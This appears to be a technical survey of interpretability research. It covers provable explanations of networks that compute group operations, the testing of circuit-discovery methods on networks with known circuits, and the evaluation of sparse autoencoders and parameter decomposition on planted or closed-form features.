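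The formula may also solve a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues left open. They had expected networks to learn representations with fewer dimensions more often. But over 50 training runs on S₅, networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, the standard representation multiplied by the sign of the permutation. This was surprising because the one learned less often performs better for the same total size of weights.

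Wu and colleagues suggest that the number of vectors in the set matters more than the dimension. A full set of n vectors needs n² neurons, except for the sign, which needs only two:

| Representation | Dimension | Smallest set | Neurons for a full set | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | Most often |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | Most often |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
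| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Five-dimensional, second | 5 | 12 | 144 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

The size of the set explains the two ends of the table well. A network with 128 neurons is too small for the 400 that the six-dimensional representation needs. The evidence is weaker for the three representations in the middle, because networks learned them about equally often. Some 128-neuron networks also learned the representation that needs 144 neurons, so they must have used an incomplete set.

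*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account for networks that use squaring instead of ReLU. Its main theorem shows that, with random starting weights, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, together with its mirror image if it has one. In experiments with wide networks, more neurons settled on the higher-dimensional representations. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this to higher-dimensional representations typically being larger in the random starting weights, and to training amplifying the difference.

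The two accounts suggest opposite conclusions about S₅, but they concern different settings. The squaring networks were wide and trained on the whole multiplication table, with weights of fixed norm. The ReLU networks had few spare neurons and were trained with weight decay, which favours solutions with smaller weights.

### Proofs for a hundred networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 ReLU networks on S₅, each with 128 hidden neurons, and tried to prove the accuracy of each one:

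| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| New explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| New explanation, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |

The 50.4% is an average over very uneven results. The new proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. The coset-based proof failed on every network. It established a positive margin for its idealised networks, but the bound on the distance was always larger than that margin. The coset explanation doesn't specify the neurons' values or most of their output weights, so the proof had to use worst-case values for them.

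Based on operation counts, the new proof could be up to 120 times faster than brute force, but at this size it was only three times faster. The 0.75 seconds also exclude the time spent searching for the explanation. That search used an automated procedure that assigned a representation and a set of vectors to each neuron. Wu and colleagues ran it several times per network and kept the result with the best bound, which is legitimate because every bound is valid.

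Applying the approach elsewhere takes much more human effort. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models is that researchers have had to write them by hand. The proof for S₅ doesn't even cover modular addition, because it relies on real-valued irreducible representations and the waves for addition are complex-valued. Wu and colleagues have only preliminary results for that case. They also tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy, but the bounds weren't useful.

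### Interventions that couldn't tell explanations apart

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with causal interventions, in which they changed part of the network and found that the effect matched their prediction each time. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and 0 by itself, so these networks can't be using cosets in the way the explanation describes.

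| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the input weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set of input weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

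The effects go in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value result especially telling because the loss fell, which the matrix explanation gave no reason to expect. But the loss also fell for addition modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045.

The x/2 term in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 cancels in both kinds of network, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the logits. When a network's answer is already correct, this raises the probability it assigns to that answer. The same result would follow from any explanation in which the x/2 term cancels, so it doesn't favor the coset explanation over the others. A sharp rise in loss, however, would have been strong evidence against the coset explanation.

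### What the failed proofs revealed

When the new proof failed, Wu and colleagues examined the weights and found 45 networks that didn't fit their explanation. In some, the neurons didn't all use the same vector a. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably stopped at a poorer solution. Others lacked some of the vector pairs needed for the sum. Wu and colleagues suspect these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral.

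Studying individual neurons or measuring accuracy would not have revealed either problem, because all 100 networks matched the single-neuron findings of both earlier papers and were right on essentially every input. The explanation fitted other groups less well, failing for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and for 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

Wu and colleagues caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. For the 45 networks, they could identify specific weights that broke the pattern. The coset explanation also got 0%, although its claims about individual neurons are correct. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions for cosets may have been harsher than necessary.

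## Known circuits as a test of circuit-discovery methods

Wu and colleagues could test their explanation of the S₅ networks because they had a formula for the weights. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, and researchers increasingly use automatic methods to find the circuit behind a behaviour. They can test these methods by running them on networks with known circuits.

### How circuit discovery works

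A transformer consists of attention heads and MLPs, which are blocks of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so every component is connected to every later one. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 32,500 of these connections. A circuit-discovery method is meant to pick out the few that matter for one behaviour.

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". A corrupted version of the sentence uses three different names, so neither of the first two is the right answer. To score a connection, researchers run the model on the original sentence but replace the signal on that connection with its value from the corrupted one. A larger change in the output means the connection is more important.

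*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes several algorithms based on this idea. One of them, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, removing one connection at a time and running the model again each time. If the output barely changes, ACDC leaves that connection out permanently.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates all the scores at once. It multiplies the difference between the original and corrupted signals by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the signal. The estimate is poor if the response isn't linear, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Subnetwork probing instead trains a set of switches to turn off as much of the network as possible while keeping the output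 close to the original.

Researchers usually check a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing the output with the full model's. A faithful circuit can produce the behaviour, but the model may also produce it in other ways. Checking whether a method has missed something requires a model whose circuits are already known.

Circuit-discovery methods for language models have usually been tested against circuits that researchers found by hand. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, scored their method against three such circuits, which they called the ground truth. But these circuits came from the same kind of experiment that the automatic methods perform. The hand-found circuit for indirect object identification reproduces 87% of the gap between the logits of the two names, so it is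 incomplete even by its discoverers' measure. If an automatic method finds a different circuit, either circuit could be wrong.

More reliable answer keys come from networks built to contain a particular circuit. Most of those in use are compiled from programs or specially trained, rather than derived from closed-form solutions to modular arithmetic.

### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr is a tool that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do. One program calculates, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. In the compiled two-layer network, the first MLP marks each x and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. Anyone who has read the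 program knows which components a circuit-discovery method should find.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and it uses only a small part of its capacity. Each feature also has its own direction in the activations, whereas trained networks are thought to represent many features in overlapping directions. A method could do well on a compiled network just because the unused parts are inactive.

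### Training a network to keep a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built the InterpBench benchmark to make the weights more natural while keeping the correct circuit known. It contains 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the prescribed circuit comes from a Tracr program. For the last, it is a simplified version of the circuit that researchers found by hand for indirect object identification.

Gupta and colleagues match each component of the compiled network to a component of a new, larger one. During training, they run both networks on one input but give a matched pair of components the values those components would have for another input. Training penalises the new network if its output differs from the compiled network's. This trains each matched component in the new network to do the same computation as its counterpart.

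A network that should compute 3x + 2 could give the required output after every swap within the circuit even if a component outside the circuit contributed part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the values of components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the required output every time on held-out data.

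The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. When the researchers removed the components that ACDC had rejected, these networks also lost accuracy in a pattern closer to that of ordinary networks than Tracr's networks did. The networks are still tiny, and each does only one task.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, although earlier tests on a handful of circuits had found little difference between them. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did badly.

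*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran these methods on 16 networks, 15 from InterpBench and one that its researchers trained in the same way. It also used a harder test, which measured how many of the true circuit's connections a method finds when it may keep no more connections than that circuit has. In the table below, precision is the share of the method's chosen connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the method found. The last column averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes.

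| Method | Median AUROC | Median precision | Median recall | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

EAP typically missed about 40% of the circuit despite an AUROC of 0.96, because circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of the connections. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 connections form the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.96, an average circuit connection ranks below 4% of the other 247, or about ten of them. Those ten are enough to fill most of the top 15 places.

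A method can also be more faithful than another but less correct. Subnetwork probing on connections preserved the behaviour much better than EAP did, but it found less of the true circuit. If the true circuit had not been known, subnetwork probing would have looked like the better method.

EAP did badly in the original tests but came third in the reruns. The two sets of tests used different selections of networks, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* used other networks with known circuits to tune how it interpreted each method's scores. So even when the correct circuits are known, a ranking of methods can depend on details of the test.

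### The right circuit depends on the ablation

An answer key also needs to define what counts as using a connection. In the network that calculates the proportion of x's, the attention head receives one signal directly from the input. It uses only the part of this signal that gives each character's position, and the positions are the same for every text. Replacing the signal with its value from another text therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection look irrelevant, but replacing it with zero deletes the positions and the network fails.

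*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a method can seem to miss part of a circuit because the answer key defines the circuit differently. Conmy and colleagues had tested their method, ACDC, on two Tracr networks, along with subnetwork probing and a third, gradient-based method. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit. But the answer key listed the connections that matter when signals are set to zero, whereas the methods replaced signals with values from other inputs or estimated the effect of doing so.

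Miller and colleagues wrote a second answer key, listing only the connections that matter under the second kind of replacement. They also adapted two of the three methods to score connections instead of whole components. With these changes, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail because their results under the second kind of replacement were checked against a key made for the first.

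Each key is right for a different definition of the task. The connection belongs to the circuit if the task includes keeping track of positions, but not if the task is only to respond to differences between texts. The same choice arises in language models. Zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for a circuit that determines that a name should come next and then selects the name. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only for the part that selects the name.

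In InterpBench, the measured effect of components outside the circuits also depends on the ablation method. These components have no effect when researchers replace their activity with an average, but some do when researchers set it to zero (zero ablation). Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the prescribed circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

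### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed ablation, there may be no single right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

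The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, presumably because it left less of the network unused.

Toy networks may be unusually redundant, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) found a similar result in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. After 20 such searches, the circuits had only 11 connections in common.

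Chen and colleagues also found a chain of three connections that by itself chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing connections one at a time would therefore give no reason to keep any of them.

Their theoretical explanation relies on margins. If many connections each add a little to the output, different subsets can give nearly the same total, and any difference smaller than the margin leaves the answer unchanged.

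This also suggests that fewer circuits should meet a stricter standard, which one of their experiments supports. They repeatedly ran a method called edge pruning, which learns which connections to keep. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the two most different ones shared 6% of their combined connections. This overlap rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Part of the variety among circuits therefore comes from how little they had to reproduce.

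Other recent work suggests that the number of alternatives varies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain neuron groups in three families of language models. Alternative groups that could produce the answer were common when the model was unsure and rarer when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that varying the analysis produced different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so two circuits can fit the same behaviour on a test set without being equivalent.

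*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports that, as of November 2026, no established method produced unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. Compact proofs don't fill this gap, because they certify what a network or circuit does without showing that no other circuit would fit.

### What a formula adds to the answer key

In Tracr and InterpBench, the answer key lists the parts of the network that matter, and most of the network is idle by design. They test whether a method can separate the working parts from the rest. A closed-form network allows a different test because every neuron may be in use, and the formula gives the exact effect, on any input, of removing any combination of neurons.

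The nine-neuron network that adds modulo 7 illustrates this test, though the results here are derived from the formula, not taken from a published experiment. For the inputs 1 and 3, the neuron with frequency 1 and phase 0° has input weights of 0.623 and −0.901. Their sum is −0.277, and its square is 0.077. No output weight is larger than 1, so removing the neuron shifts no logit by more than 0.08, compared with a margin of 2.6. The margin rises slightly because the neuron was lowering the right answer's logit.

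A method that removes parts one at a time on these inputs would rank the neuron as unimportant. For the inputs 3 and 4, however, the neuron's activation is 3.247. Removing it lowers the right answer's logit from 3.75 to 0.50 and raises the logits of the wrong answers 3 and 4 to 1.43, so the network makes a mistake.

Replacing the neuron's activation with its average over all 49 inputs, which is exactly 1, gives different results:

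| Change to the neuron | Margin for inputs 1 and 3 | Margin for inputs 3 and 4 | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 2.63 | 49 of 49 |
| Set to zero | 2.68 | −0.92 | 47 of 49 |
| Set to its average | 1.22 | 0.98 | 49 of 49 |

For the inputs 1 and 3, zero ablation makes the neuron look irrelevant, but mean ablation halves the margin. For 3 and 4, only zero ablation changes the answer. Miller and colleagues' point about ablation methods therefore applies even to a network that can be written in one line of algebra.

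Setting any one of the other eight neurons to zero leaves at least 45 of the 49 sums correct, and setting any one to its average leaves all 49 correct. Judged by accuracy after a single mean ablation, none of the network's neurons appears necessary.

In larger networks, individual neurons are even harder to detect by removing them. A neuron's activation is never more than 4, so removing it can't change the gap between two logits by more than 8. With three neurons per frequency, a network that adds modulo 23 has 33 neurons and a margin of at least 3 × 23/8, or about 8.6, so removing any one neuron can't cause a mistake on any of the network's 529 inputs.

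The nine-neuron network also contains three circuits with no neurons in common, each 100% accurate. Each circuit consists of the three neurons at one frequency, whose combined wave always peaks at the right answer. Any two of the circuits together also work. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, but here the reason is known. Each frequency computes the same sum, and the network adds up the results to widen the margin.

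The formula also shows that a single frequency's margin can be as low as 0.056, whereas the full network's is never below 2.6. Any of the three groups will do as a circuit that gets the right answers, but only the full set of nine frequencies reproduces the logits, so explaining the network's confidence requires all nine.

Removing one neuron at a time can still be informative. The logits are sums over neurons, so the effects of removing several neurons add up. A method that measures the shift in every logit and averages its square over all 49 inputs correctly gives the nine neurons identical scores. The failures above come from testing too few inputs, or from measuring accuracy, which is unaffected by any change smaller than the margin.

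### When success carries over

Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is a minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit in a small network that does one task won't give faithful results in a large language model. This is plausible, but a method can also fail because of how the test was built. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right output. Such small gradients would handicap EAP, but an ordinary language model might not have them.

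Success on a benchmark is also limited evidence. A high score on InterpBench is evidence that a method can find a working circuit among components that training has made inactive. But Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 contains many circuits at once that choose the right name and share few connections. A method that handles inactive components well might still fail when working components can replace one another. The nine-neuron network tests how a method handles such replaceable components, but it has only one hidden layer and no inactive components. It also has no attention, so methods that score connections between attention heads would need a different test case.

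Researchers can partly measure whether an unknown network resembles a test network by removing two connections separately and then together, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. In GPT-2, removing two of the three connections in Chen and colleagues' chain together lowered accuracy by about 68 percentage points, while the drops from removing them separately added up to at most 0.3 points. If a method has succeeded only on networks where such gaps are small, that is little evidence that it works on GPT-2. Success on networks with equally large gaps would be stronger evidence, provided that the answer key and the claim about GPT-2 use the same ablation and require the circuit to reproduce the same thing.

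## Known features as a test of dictionary methods

Circuit-discovery methods choose among a network's existing parts, such as attention heads, neurons and connections. These may be the wrong units, because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Dictionary methods look for better units by rewriting a network's activations as sums of a few directions, which researchers then try to interpret. The directions aren't chosen from a known list, so it is hard to tell whether they are the right ones.

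### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Suppose that these activations form a list x of n numbers. The SAE's encoder turns x into a longer list z, and its decoder uses z to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant.

The directions d₁ to dₘ, each of length 1, are the SAE's features, and zⱼ is how strongly feature j is active. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to minimise

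‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that favours solutions with few active features. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries of z.

An SAE usually has many more features than x has entries, often 16 to 64 times as many. This makes sense only under the superposition hypothesis, which is that the larger network represents many features as overlapping directions but uses just a few of them on any one input. If the hypothesis is true, researchers hope the best sparse reconstruction will use the network's own features. But training measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so checking whether the SAE has found those features requires knowing them independently.

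### Planted features and known weights

Researchers can test an SAE on known features without using a neural network. They choose some directions, generate artificial activations by adding up a few at a time, and check whether the SAE recovers the directions. Such a test can be very large and precise. However, the activations don't come from a network's computation, so recovering the directions shows only that the SAE can separate a sum into its parts.

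A network with known weights, such as a compiled Tracr network or the cosine network for modular addition, allows a harder test. Its activations come from real inputs and lead to an answer, so researchers can also test whether the features help explain how the network computes it.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions. The researchers gave four SAE designs the correct numbers of total and active features. Nobody knows these numbers for a real network.

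When all the planted features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. It allows a fixed number of active features for each activation, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

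They then made some features much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common.

The task is hard because some inactive features match the activation as well as active ones do. If 20 features of similar strength add up to an activation, each accounts for about a twentieth of its squared length, so a typical active feature has a cosine of about 1/√20, or 0.22, with the activation. For an inactive feature, the cosine is random, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Among 3,180 inactive features, about 40 will exceed 0.22 by chance. An encoder that compares each feature with the activation separately will therefore often pick inactive ones, and these still help with the reconstruction. TopK's success shows that the problem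 can be solved, at least when all the features are equally common.

Nobody can count the correct features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. Some kept random directions throughout training, some could move each direction only about 37 degrees from its random starting point, and others had a random encoder. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of how well a few features identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, although this doesn't prove that the ordinary SAEs' features are meaningless.

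In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted features more like those researchers expect in language. They used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some tended to occur together, and many belonged to hierarchies, as "golden retriever" belongs to "dog". The SAEs had only 4,096 features each, because an SAE for a real model presumably also has fewer features than the model does.

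The best SAE design scored 0.88 on F1, which combines recall (how often a feature is active when it should be) with precision (how often its activations are correct). Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels scored 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't fully extract.

The design with the best reconstruction was among the worst at finding features. It uses matching pursuit, which picks one feature, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the feature that best fits what is left. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the other designs' reconstructions got worse, as expected. Matching pursuit's reconstruction improved, but its directions moved further from the true ones. It was overfitting by using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

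*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about flexible encoders. It attributes the failures of SAEs to their use of one fixed encoder for every activation, and argues that older methods, which search for the best combination separately for each activation, can recover the underlying factors. Both findings could be right. A separate search helps if the directions are correct, but while the method is still learning the directions, the search can also make wrong ones fit well.

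### Testing the benchmarks with a perfect SAE

Planted features can also show whether the usual benchmarks give better SAEs higher scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built an oracle, an artificial SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. A sound benchmark should rank it above any trained SAE.

Spurious correlation removal, a common benchmark, sometimes gave higher scores to less accurate SAEs. It starts with a classifier trained on data where two concepts always occur together, for example where all doctors are men. Researchers then switch off the SAE features linked to the unwanted concept and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the usual setting of ten features, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin switched off 500 features, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower, with a rank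 correlation of −0.64.

Another benchmark measures whether switching off the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class. At its usual setting, its scores were essentially uncorrelated with the accuracy of the directions (−0.03).

Sparse probing, which uses a few SAE features to detect a concept, did much better. The correlation between its scores and the accuracy of the directions reached 0.87 on some tasks. But on the simplest tasks nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their directions varied widely in accuracy. Sparse probing is therefore more useful for identifying a bad SAE than for comparing two good ones.

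All these planted features are straight directions that combine by addition, which is what SAEs are designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum standard and leave features that form curves or surfaces to future work. Modular addition has such features, because its numbers lie on circles.

### Why waves don't suit a sparse dictionary

The results in this part follow from the formula for the nine-neuron network that adds modulo 7, not from an experiment with SAEs. Let x be the nine sums that enter the neurons, before squaring. For a neuron with frequency k and phase φ, write θₐ for 2πka/7 and θ_b for 2πkb/7. The neuron's entry in x is

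cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = cos φ · (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

Each frequency therefore uses two directions, one for the cosines and one for the sines. Three frequencies use six directions in a nine-dimensional space, so this network doesn't need superposition.

The two directions aren't unique, because turning both by the same angle within their plane gives another pair that reconstructs x equally well. The sparsity penalty is also nearly the same for every such pair. Its average over all 49 inputs, leaving out the factor λ, stays between 5.98 and 6.02 at every angle.

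The waves aren't sparse, either. A frequency's contribution has a length proportional to |cos(πk(a − b)/7)|, which is never zero, so all three frequencies are active on every input. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs four features per frequency, one each for the positive and negative parts of the cosine and sine. On average, 5.6 of these 12 features are active, which is nearly half, compared with 0.6% in the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

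A much sparser dictionary has one direction for each number from 0 to 6, given by that number's nine input weights. Since x is the sum of the weights for a and b, two of these features reconstruct it exactly, or one if a and b are equal.

| | Waves | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 12 | 7 |
| Active on average | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Average sparsity penalty, without λ | 5.98 | 4.24 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

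An SAE's simple encoder can even read off the numbers exactly. If u is the list of input weights for the number 3, then

ReLU((u · x + 1.5)/5.25)

equals 1 if one of the inputs is 3, 2 if both are, and 0 otherwise.

The number dictionary is better than the waves by the SAE's objective. Its features are also easy to interpret, because each is active exactly when its number is one of the inputs. But they only identify the inputs. The network adds by squaring, which multiplies the weight for a by the weight for b, and in the number dictionary this happens entirely in the interaction between two features.

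Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) state conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Roughly, only a few features may be active at once, and every small combination of features must occur with varied strengths. They point out that no method can separate two features that always occur together. A frequency's cosine and sine nearly always do, as both are active on 42 of the 49 inputs and only the cosine is active on the other 7.

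The number dictionary doesn't meet the conditions either, because each number always contributes with the same strength. As a result, x has another exact dictionary with 28 features, one for each unordered pair of inputs. This dictionary is even sparser, since only one feature is active at a time, but an encoder like the one above couldn't compute it. The activation for the pair (1, 3) lies halfway between those for (1, 1) and (3, 3), so any linear test that detects it also detects at least one of the other two.

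Text may suit these methods better than arithmetic does. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on two large models that represent text as vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 features. Their theory predicts this if the models have a fixed set of underlying features. The matches show that the method gives stable results, but not that the models compute with those features.

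A trained network may also differ from the nine-neuron one. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies to add modulo 113. If its activations lay entirely in the ten corresponding directions, a simple encoder couldn't identify all 113 numbers exactly. The formula alone doesn't determine what an SAE would find in that transformer.

### Penalising interactions between features

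If the important computation happens where features interact, a dictionary method could try to measure those interactions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* derives such a measure from a compact proof for crosscoders, which are dictionary methods that cover several layers at once. Features that feed the same neuron affect one another's contributions, because the ReLU of a sum isn't the sum of the ReLUs.

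The proposed proof keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on that occasion, and counts the rest as possible error. Apart from a scaling factor for each layer, a non-dominant feature j adds

(size of the neuron's output weights) × |contribution of j to the neuron's input|.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also penalizes a closely related quantity during training, the average size of all non-dominant contributions. Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied about 30% of the total contribution to a neuron in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with about 25% more error.

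With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty reduced the full reconstruction's performance more, roughly halving it in that layer. The bounds became informative for single layers of neurons but remained vacuous for the whole model.

The same penalty worked less well on a transformer that does modular addition. The reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* attributes this to each neuron's need for both the sine and the cosine of its frequency, which means no single feature can supply nearly all of its input.

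The formula suggests that this is only part of the reason. For a neuron with phase φ, the contributions of the cosine and the sine are proportional to |cos φ · cos ψ| and |sin φ · sin ψ|, where ψ is half the summed angle. If φ and ψ are evenly spread, the larger contribution makes up on average

½ + 4 ln 2/π²

of the total, or about 78%. In an idealised network, sine and cosine features could therefore exceed 60% without any reconstruction error.

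More features would raise the limit further. As in the pizza algorithm, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. A dictionary with two features for each line, one for each direction, would need only one active feature per frequency, and the dominant share would be 100%. The sharp rise at 60% may therefore come partly from the crosscoder's number of features, its training, or parts of the transformer that the idealised network leaves out.

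### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that satisfy three conditions:

- Together, the components add up to the original weights.
- As few components as possible are needed on any one input.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank.

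The components of a weight decomposition must sum to the network's weights, so if one component isn't part of those weights, another has to cancel it. SAEs have no similar constraint and can learn directions that the network never uses.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. When only one input is active, the network uses only that input's column of the weight matrix, so the method's components can naturally be checked against the five columns. The method found all five directions almost perfectly, but its components were about 11% too small. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) largely removed this shrinkage. Its method splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, predicts which pieces matter for each input, and trains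 the pieces so that shrinking the rest by random amounts leaves the output unchanged.

In the nine-neuron network for modular addition, the inputs 1 and 3 use only two of the seven columns of the input matrix, and removing the other five changes nothing. Splitting the same matrix into cosines and sines gives six rank-one pieces, all of which are needed on 42 of the 49 inputs. Under these conditions, parameter decomposition should therefore favour one component per number, as an SAE should. That would correctly describe which weights each input uses, but it would miss the cosine pattern that relates the columns. This prediction is again derived from the formula, not measured.

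### A disputed answer key

The correct features were less certain for another of the test networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. If it used one neuron per function, it could compute only half of them. The trained network did better and spread each function over several neurons, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, which they called compressed computation. Their method found 100 components, one for each function.

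Bushnaq and colleagues agreed with the earlier result for the matrix that leads into the neurons but not for the one that leads out, where they found a single component of rank 50 instead of 100 components. They write that they were originally unsure which answer was correct. They prefer the new one partly because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they attribute the old one to a badly chosen setting. This argument is reasonable, but it uses the output of the method being tested to change the answer that the method is tested against.

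*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* raised the more basic objection that the network's advantage over one neuron per function apparently came from exploiting accidental mixing of its inputs, not from fitting 100 functions into 50 neurons. The network represents its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which typically overlap by about 3%. A path around the neurons therefore mixes a little of every input into each output, and the neurons have to correct for it. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

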